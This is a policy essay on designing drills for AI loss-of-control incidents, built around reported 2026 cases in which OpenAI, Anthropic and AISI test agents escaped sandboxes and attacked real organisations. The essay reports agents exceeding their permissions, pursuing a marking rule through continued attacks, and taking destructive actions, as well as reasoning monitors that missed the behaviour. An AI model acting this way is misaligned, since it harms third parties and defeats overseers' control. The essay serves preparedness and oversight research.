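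## What would a drill for loss of control need to simulate?

Nobody can safely release a runaway AI system for practice, so a loss-of-control drill needs a stand-in. Almost everything else can be real, including the alerts, the telephone calls and the off switches. Two cases from the summer of 2026 suggest what to rehearse. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI took more than a week to realise this, and Anthropic took months.

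### Gaps in detection, escalation and containment

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It found gaps in the ability of governments and developers to detect such an event, escalate it and contain it.

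Detection depends mostly on the developers, who test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. Outside evaluators check only a limited part of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If someone has downloaded and altered an open-source model, there may be nobody monitoring it. Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most, so two engineers could read the same log and reach opposite conclusions.

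Companies' safety frameworks handle escalation differently, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer worried about an incident at midnight therefore has no rule to cite when a manager asks whether it can wait until morning.

Firewalls and malware detection remain essential for containment but may not be enough. Containment may fail altogether if the AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

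The report recommends that developers write clear escalation procedures, test them in regular exercises, and prepare fast and flexible containment measures. Escalation is the easiest to rehearse because it mainly involves people and telephones. Improving detection and containment requires new research as well as practice, though a drill can show how much time the existing tools leave to respond.

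### How bad an event to rehearse

The size of the simulated disaster determines who has to take part in the drill. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. It rates 12 concrete scenarios from the literature for severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun).

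| Degree | What happens | A suitable drill |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | A developer's on-call staff stop a misbehaving agent and warn anyone it has affected |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain | Developers, cloud providers and ministers decide what to shut down, while hospitals and utilities work without it |
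| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | None for the aftermath; officials practise acting while they can still contain the system |

The three degrees of loss of control come from Stix and colleagues, and the drills are suggestions based on those degrees. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their paper, argues in general terms for responding differently to each degree. If governments treat all three alike, they may overreact to small failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

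*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes events where regaining control is extremely costly from events where it is impossible. Only the first kind needs a response plan, while the second calls for changes made in advance, such as giving energy infrastructure physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

During an incident, however, staff won't know whether they are dealing with a Deviation or the start of something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is more useful then, because its five-level scale grades the evidence so far. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. At level 4, there are widespread incidents, measurable harm and signs that the system is hiding what it does. At level 5, the controls have failed and attempts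 to correct the system don't work.

Organisers could base their injects on this scale, starting with a level 2 oddity and adding evidence until somebody raises the alarm. One weakness is that the scale mostly covers incidents in "production", meaning systems in real use. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during internal tests, so staff who applied the scale literally might have rated them too low.

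### Who noticed the 2026 incidents, and how long it took

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give a detailed timeline. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant the messages were.

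On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not whose it was, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

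Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. Shutting down the models took longer, even though they ran on OpenAI's own computers. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the main model's family, but they later found another version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

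Anthropic discovered its incidents by reading old records. It started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Thursday 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday it sent notices to its testing partner and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed anything.

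In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | One in January, three from April onwards |
| Earliest sign that staff saw | Late May | None reported before the July search |
| How the company found out | Security alert on 19 July, then an investigation | Search of old records in July and August |
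| First notice to victims | 20 July | 27 July for the first three incidents |
| Public statement | 21 July | 30 July for the first three incidents |
| Longest wait before a victim heard | About nine days | About three months for the April case, at least six for the January one |

In both companies, most of the delay came before anyone understood what had happened. Once they understood, OpenAI told its victim the same day and Anthropic took a weekend. A drill that opens with "an AI system has escaped" would therefore skip the stage that took longest. It would also leave out the competitor's public statement that prompted Anthropic to look. Organisers could introduce a similar statement during the drill and see whether anyone checks the company's own records.

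Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded faster when agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations. It opened an investigation within an hour of noticing unusual activity on 28 July, according to Cyber Daily. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI quickly declared an incident and ended its tests. The comparison somewhat favours AISI, because OpenAI's announcement a week earlier had given every tester a reason to be watchful. Even so, opening an investigation within an hour of first suspicion is a useful target for a drill.

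### How it differs from a network intrusion

In the Chinese exercises, defenders earn points for tracing the attack team. Defenders who traced an escaped AI agent would eventually reach a company that might be as surprised as they were. They couldn't arrest the agent, and they might struggle to guess its goal. In the Hugging Face case, many agents had already found the answer their test required but kept attacking to satisfy a marking rule that OpenAI wasn't using. An investigator who assumed the motive was spying or theft would have been wrong.

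The evidence is also easier to explain away. On 27 June the staff were looking at signs of hacking that came from a hacking test. Monitoring software can make the same mistake. Anthropic later ran some of its newer monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that review a model's written reasoning missed the most worrying incident because they treated as true the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Organisers should sometimes give players a reassuring monitor report that turns out to be wrong.

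The developer is the best source of information about an incident because it has the records and the engineers who know the model. But it may also have caused the incident, and it has a reputation to protect. Its first account may be wrong even if everyone is honest. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as intended. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

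A drill needs people to play the developer, with accurate logs, incomplete knowledge and a lawyer who advises them to say little. The government players need a source of information other than the developer, such as outside investigators. OpenAI, for example, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Judges could time how long it takes outside investigators to get access to the logs.

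Finding every copy would be much harder if the system had spread to several cloud providers, because each would have to find the right machines, decide whether to believe the request and check what else would go offline with them. Gruetzemacher expects the problem to grow abruptly, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many more than two or three. A scenario in which the players lose one site, then two, then three would give them too much time to adjust.

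Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. A drill needs to test both, because dormant copies could start again when the networks come back. Most drills end when the players switch the system off. A loss-of-control drill should continue until somebody has to decide whether to reconnect the first data centre despite conflicting advice. For example, three engineers might say it is clean while a fourth says they haven't checked the backups.

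A shutdown can also do serious harm. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of networks. The most drastic class includes cutting electricity and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. OpenAI was shutting down an internal research model, so its customers noticed nothing. Switching off a model that a hospital uses to sort emergency patients could hurt someone within the hour.

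The right kind of shutdown depends on what has gone wrong. For accidents, such as many trading agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. They act at once and are easy to reset. If a system is working against its operators, people should authorise each step and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. Players may not know at first which case they face, so a sensible first step would be one that suits both, such as isolating one facility.

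### Four stand-ins for a runaway system

| Stand-in | What it tests | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Who decides, on what evidence and with what authority | The AI does only what the writers imagined, and players learn too early that it is responsible |
| Human team playing the AI | How defenders cope with an opponent that adapts | The team is slower and more sensible than a group of agents |
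| Scripted program on a sealed replica | Whether staff can find and stop every copy, and how quickly | Staff learn the script, and it contains no surprises |
| Real model on a sealed replica | Monitoring tools, and reactions to behaviour nobody planned | The seal fails, or the model behaves differently because it is in a drill |

A **written scenario**, as in RAND's "Day After AGI" series, is the only one of the four that can safely cover a worldwide disaster. It can also reproduce the early confusion if the organisers vary the cause. They could give three groups the same strange log entries, caused by an escaped agent in one version, a human hacker in another and a faulty software update in the third, without telling the players which version they had. A group that shut down a cloud region over a faulty update would learn that an emergency response can do needless damage, which it couldn't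 learn if it knew from the start that an AI was attacking.

A **human team** can surprise the defenders, and it can work on a real network under the Chinese rules because people stop when the organisers tell them to. To resemble a group of AI agents, the team would have to work in shifts around the clock and share every discovery at once. OpenAI describes agents that divided up the work and offered each other help, but also got in one another's way. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. To imitate this behaviour, the organisers could tell one player to pursue a pointless goal and another to sabotage the rest. Without such instructions, the defenders would face a disciplined team of consultants, as they already do in the Chinese exercises.

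A **scripted program** is best for measuring a shutdown. Suppose the organisers build a replica with four imitation cloud providers and place 40 copies of a harmless program on it. Each copy does nothing but send a signal every minute. The staff stop 37 copies in two hours but need another nine hours to find the last three. Next year the organisers can hide the copies in different places and see whether the staff are faster. The program shouldn't be able to copy itself. If the system is meant to return in the scenario, the organisers can switch on a copy they placed in advance.

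Only a **real model** can do something that neither the players nor the organisers expected. It is also by far the riskiest choice, because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents began in environments that were supposed to be closed. AISI reports another case, in which a setup mistake made a test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

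Telling a model that it is in a drill could make a leak into real systems worse. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One concluded that it was seeing a replica of the entire internet. A model in a loss-of-control drill would have a similar reason to think its actions couldn't hurt anyone.

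Drill results are hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, the model involved in the incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. A model might behave worse in a drill because it expects that no one will be hurt, or better because it expects to be evaluated.

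An organiser who still wants to use a real model could start with the precautions AISI took after its incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a pause of about two months in its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. Clear instructions would help too. The agents in AISI's test had no explicit instructions on how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI.

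For most drills, the extra realism of using a real model isn't worth the risk. A scripted program can test the shutdown, and a human team can play an opponent that adapts. A real model is most useful for testing the monitors, which a few specialists can do without involving a hospital or a ministry. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, so these tests are becoming more important.

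### What people can rehearse for real today

Some of the most valuable practice needs no imitation AI system at all.

A drill would need to simulate reaching the right people at night. OpenAI now pages its staff at any hour for severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, the staff who decided on 27 June that they didn't need to stop the test would have needed a reason to let it continue.

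To test the rule, organisers could send an unannounced, ambiguous alert at three in the morning and time how long it takes someone to answer, find a person with authority and pause the work. Some of the alerts should be false alarms that a careful engineer can rule out. If staff have to pause an expensive training run twice a week over false alarms, they may start finding reasons to dismiss alerts just before they would have to pause.

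The organisers should also test how easily an outsider can report an incident to the developer. A security analyst at another company could ring the developer's public number on a Sunday and say that an AI agent seems to be attacking the analyst's company's servers. The caller may get through quickly or spend hours with customer support. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact three days before they realised they were dealing with the same incident, so the drill should record both when the two sides first speak and when they compare their evidence.

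To practise suspending a model, a developer could withdraw a little-used one for an hour, after warning its customers, and move them to an older version. Before the drill, the organisers could start an extra copy in a neglected part of the company's systems, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July. They should time how long staff take to shut down every copy. Staff should then have to get approval to restart the model, because OpenAI now wants clear rules on who may restore a system as well as who may stop it.

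Chinese developers would also have a reason to try this. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2025 update of China's AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework also proposes a "one-click control", which would be easy to try on a model with few users.

The safest time to practise cutting off a computing cluster is during planned maintenance, when the operator has already moved important work elsewhere. Staff should disconnect the network first, since they can restore it quickly. Cutting the power is difficult because operators build data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries and generators may keep the machines running after staff switch off the mains supply, so the drill has to include them too.

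Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the cluster if someone interferes with the breaker. Engineers can test this by blocking the breaker's control signal and checking whether the connection drops. When the machines restart, they should run in a restricted "safe mode" while staff look for anything left behind. The operator will also learn how long a restart takes, which a minister would want to know before ordering a shutdown.

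**Running essential services without AI.** In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Services that depend on AI would then sometimes need to work without it, as hospitals need to work through a power cut.

A hospital could begin with a four-hour drill on a quiet afternoon. Nurses would sort incoming patients by hand while the AI system kept running with its decisions hidden from them. A senior doctor would compare the two sets of decisions and step in if a patient was at risk. The hospital would measure waiting times and mistakes, and end the drill at once if a rush of real emergencies came in. Later rounds could take place at night, or include the ambulance service and the pharmacy if they depend on the same model.

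These rehearsals may reveal that people have lost skills. Gruetzemacher counts that kind of dependence as a form of loss of control, since a society that can't manage without a system can't really decide to switch it off. A minister who knows that the city's hospitals have coped for 12 hours without the model is also more likely to order a shutdown in time than one who has to guess how many patients a shutdown would kill.

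## Who could run such drills, and under what rules?

A hospital can decide by itself to spend an afternoon without AI, but a drill that also involves an AI developer, a cloud provider and the police needs someone who can persuade or order them all to take part. No authority in China or elsewhere seems to have the powers over AI companies that the Ministry of Public Security has over network owners, so an organiser would probably have to rely on the powers of several bodies.

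### Powers over AI companies

The ministry can press organisations to join an exercise, approve attacks that would otherwise be illegal, rank the participants and summon managers who leave serious weaknesses unrepaired. Chinese AI developers and cloud providers run networks too, so the ministry could probably already include them in an exercise. If an attack team copied a model's parameters from a developer's server, the developer would have failed an ordinary test of network security.

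It is less clear who could order a drill about the model's own behaviour. The ministry's powers are for protecting networks, and an AI agent can ignore its instructions without breaking into anything. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who wants the State Council to be able to suspend dangerous AI, complains that China's AI rules are fragmented and leave authority unclear.

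American rules have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues describe laws in California and New York that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, carry them out and report serious incidents, but they don't mention a power for either state to run a drill. California's law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to rehearse a shutdown twice a year would presumably break the law by skipping a rehearsal. This is an inference from the law's general duty, and it helps only if companies make the promise. Both laws are aimed at developers, so the cloud company that could disconnect the machines might have no duty to take part.

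### Three possible organisers

The police ministry has the most experience, having led live exercises for ten years, and its officers would have to investigate a criminal attack anyway. That makes it the obvious organiser for a drill about hacked hospitals. But a developer may not want to show its logs to a body that could later investigate it. The ministry also doesn't seem to publish results that other companies could learn from. Its close work with i-SOON, which the US government accuses of hacking, would give foreign developers another reason not to take part.

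The Cyberspace Administration has more leverage over developers, because it could make a drill a condition of registering a public AI service. CNCERT, its technical centre, already collects incident reports and warned the public about OpenClaw. However, as Zhang and colleagues explain, companies pass the security assessment before release by showing, for example, respect for "core socialist values" and fair dealing with customers. Checking for these does little to prepare an assessor to judge whether engineers can stop a runaway agent. Registration also doesn't cover models that the public never uses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and a Chinese developer could run similar tests on a model it had never registered.

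A third possibility is an organiser outside both bodies, such as a university laboratory or an AI safety institute. Companies might admit more to an organiser that can't punish them, and it would be freer to publish what it learned. But it couldn't compel anyone to take part, authorise an attack on a working network or order repairs. It would also need money, and if AI companies paid, it would have much the same conflict of interest as the security firms in the Chinese exercises.

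*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes giving AI safety institutes government funding and formal mandates to respond to crises. It also recommends that governments settle in advance what would trigger emergency decisions. An institute with such a mandate would need to practise, but it shouldn't assess its own performance. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, dealt with an incident in one of its own tests in July.

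It would probably be best to divide the work, although none of these sources proposes this. In China, the Cyberspace Administration could require developers to take part, and the police ministry could authorise any attacks on networks. An outside team would write the scenario, judge the result and keep the detailed records. The weakness of this arrangement is that the two government bodies spent years disputing who was in charge of infrastructure protection, so they would need to agree in writing beforehand on who can halt the drill.

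### Four choices of rule

| Choice | Case for the first | Case for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | The least prepared companies can't stay away | Volunteers are likely to cooperate and share more |
| Announced or unannounced | Staff can make backups and protect customers | The drill shows how people perform on an ordinary night |
| Ranked or unranked | Managers pay attention and find money for repairs | Staff have less reason to hide mistakes |
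| Published or secret | Outsiders can press for repairs | Criminals don't learn about weaknesses that are still open |

Voluntary promises have led to some testing, but outsiders can't check it. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese AI companies pledged in December 2024 to test their models continuously, including with simulated attacks. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

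Making drills compulsory for every small chatbot company would waste a lot of effort. A regulator could instead require a drill only when a model nears a "yellow line", an early warning that it is becoming dangerous. The term comes from a voluntary framework published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which also sets "red lines" that no model should cross. Requiring a drill would go further than the framework, which calls for extra precautions near a yellow line.

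How much notice organisers give can depend on what might go wrong in the drill. A drill that only involves a telephone call doesn't need two months' warning, but customers need warning before a developer withdraws a model they use. For drills in between, the organisers could announce a three-month window and tell only one senior person at each company the date. That person could call off the drill if a real emergency began.

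Secrecy is reasonable until the company has repaired the weakness, but it needs a time limit. Otherwise, the longer a company took to make repairs, the longer it could keep the weakness secret. The organisers could publish a summary, without details that would help an attacker, once the repairs pass a retest or after six months, whichever comes first.

### Ranking or blameless review?

Scoring changes how people behave. Chinese defence teams worked hard at tracing attackers once tracing could earn them extra points. But an AI drill is difficult to score because the company under test holds much of the evidence.

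In a network exercise the organisers record the attackers' traffic, so a bank can't easily hide a break-in, but in an AI drill the developer controls the logs and messages that show when its staff first noticed something odd. Suppose one developer reports 12 faults after a drill, including an alert that an engineer dismissed, and another reports three. If the organisers rank companies by the number of faults, the second developer will place higher, although it may have had better defences or may just have reported less on legal advice.

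The blameless investigations that Zhang and colleagues recommend would protect the engineer who owned up. Similarly, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers doesn't treat a company's report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Repairs could still be mandatory under either approach, whereas they are optional after Cyber Storm.

It should be possible to keep some of the benefit of both. Judges could score only what outsiders can measure, such as how long a developer took to answer the telephone or how many copies of a test program its staff found. Companies would face no penalty for faults their staff reported, but would be penalised for hiding a fault or missing a repair deadline. Each company would learn its score privately, because a public ranking of five rival developers would promote the winner and could drive customers away from the loser, giving companies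 a strong incentive to hide problems.

The organisers could also test whether ranking companies leads them to conceal faults. They could plant ten known faults in a replica of a developer's systems and count how many appear in its report. Staff will miss some, but they should miss about as many with a ranking as without one. If companies reported eight faults on average when the results were private and only four when they expected a published ranking, the ranking would probably be leading them to hide faults. With so few leading developers, it might take several years of drills to be confident.

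### Dangerous skills and company secrets

A drill with real attackers gives them practice at using AI to break into networks. It could also expose a developer's model, training methods or customer conversations to outsiders. The organisers can reduce both dangers but can't remove them.

Organisers can vet the people involved, and Qi'anxin's handbook already calls for background checks and confidentiality agreements. Vetting might keep out a criminal, but it won't stop a trusted expert from later using the same skills for an intelligence agency. A better safeguard is to show the dangerous material to only a few people, perhaps just the attack team and one or two judges.

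Sealed systems keep attack tools and stolen parameters away from real networks as long as the seal holds, but several seals failed in 2026. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asked there how anyone could build test environments that would actually constrain these models. If a drill is mainly about decisions, the organisers can avoid the containment problem by using a fictional model.

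The remaining safeguard is to limit which findings each party receives. The developer could get everything, the regulator could get a list of faults and repair dates, and other developers could get the general lesson without the company's name. None of them would need the model's parameters, because judges can time a shutdown without knowing how the model was trained.

A Chinese organiser would struggle to promise full secrecy because companies in China have to report flaws in their products to the government. A foreign developer could reasonably worry about this requirement if a drill found a flaw in software it sells worldwide.

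### What American and Chinese experts discussed in 2026

An AI agent that escapes in one country could rent computers in another, so a national drill may leave out much of the response. American and Chinese experts discussed loss of control over AI several times in 2026, though most public accounts come from the American side.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in late April, which they made as researchers and former officials rather than for the government. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, adapted from how intelligence agencies look for warnings of a crisis. Karson Elmgren spoke about monitoring AI systems in several layers, partly with other AI systems. Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. The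 three also met Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives in private, and left convinced there was a basis for structured talks. They don't say what their Chinese counterparts proposed, so readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

The trip wasn't unusual. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities. R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one of them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which includes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats among the concerns that the United States and China share.

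The speakers at the October discussion focused on modest first steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Sheehan favoured technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, including in systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for it. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the experts it quotes all work at American think tanks or institutes, so the article is better evidence of American thinking than of Chinese thinking.

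The US and Chinese governments have taken small steps in the same direction. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes enforcement or verification. Lonergan sees them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by accident. A joint drill would also be a confidence-building measure.

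Practical details were still missing in mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover sharing test methods and a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention the AI talks or the alert line.

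A more ambitious plan came from the World Internet Conference in November 2025. About 40 Chinese and foreign specialists contributed to it, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. They called for early warning across borders, supported by shared tools and platforms for testing models, and for emergency protocols that could halt dangerous experiments, with the United Nations at the centre. The Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, organises the conference, so the plan has a route to the regulator. But AI Safety in China notes that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

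American support looks unlikely for now, given the positions reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A drill between two countries is therefore more realistic than one run through the United Nations.

### What a joint tabletop could test

The social media account 玉渊谭天, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, has published a list of questions that such a drill could use. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which draws on conversations with people close to the talks, says China and the United States need to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. The commentary is about negotiations and doesn't propose a drill, but a tabletop exercise could try out every item without touching a network.

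In a hypothetical drill, officials sit in Washington and Beijing with interpreters and a telephone line between them. An imaginary AI agent is running on rented computers in both countries. The Washington players have some of the developer's logs, while the Beijing players see only that something is attacking a port. Each group grades the incident and decides what to tell the other. If Washington calls it a minor fault and Beijing calls it a national emergency, the two governments need to agree on a common scale for grading incidents before they work on a faster telephone line.

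The organisers should also check whether a translated warning is understood as intended. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of weapons knowledge, so an American official who received a warning in those words might spend the first hour looking for the wrong kind of incident.

In another version, the Beijing players know that a Chinese company's agent is responsible and that nobody ordered the attack. They have to decide whether to say so, and the Washington players have to decide whether to believe them. Whether Washington believes them could greatly affect its response, because RAND's players gave very different advice depending on whom they blamed. The exercise could show each side what evidence the other would find convincing.

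Retired officials and academics could play first, since they can speak more freely. They might start with public information, as Chan suggests, by replaying the Hugging Face incident as if the developer and the victim had been in different countries. Serving officials would eventually have to play, because an unofficial game can't show whether the real duty officer would answer. Chan also argues that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants permission from the top to engage. Even with serving officials, a good result would be stronger evidence that the procedures work than that the players would be honest in a real emergency, since they risk nothing by sharing an imaginary secret.

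### Why live joint drills would be harder

Live drills would reveal how each country attacks and defends. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value the AI talks partly for what they reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably knows this, and a live drill would reveal far more than talks do.

The Chinese exercises' links to offensive work make this worse, because American defenders might be practising against future attackers. Beijing would have the same worry about an American team. According to AsiaOne, Bessent was still talking after the Shenzhen meeting about "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks.

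A shared cyber range would protect real networks but not the attackers' methods. Each team would either show its best techniques to a likely opponent or hold them back, and if both held back, the drill would be too easy. A joint test of containment on a real model looks even less likely. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China can't accept outside access to confidential model parameters or training processes, and American companies would probably be no more willing to show theirs to Chinese officials.

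The two governments could still test one part of a joint response live. A few times a year, each could ring the other's new alert line without warning, use a code word to mark the call as a test, and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can act. These calls would not expose any networks or attack methods.
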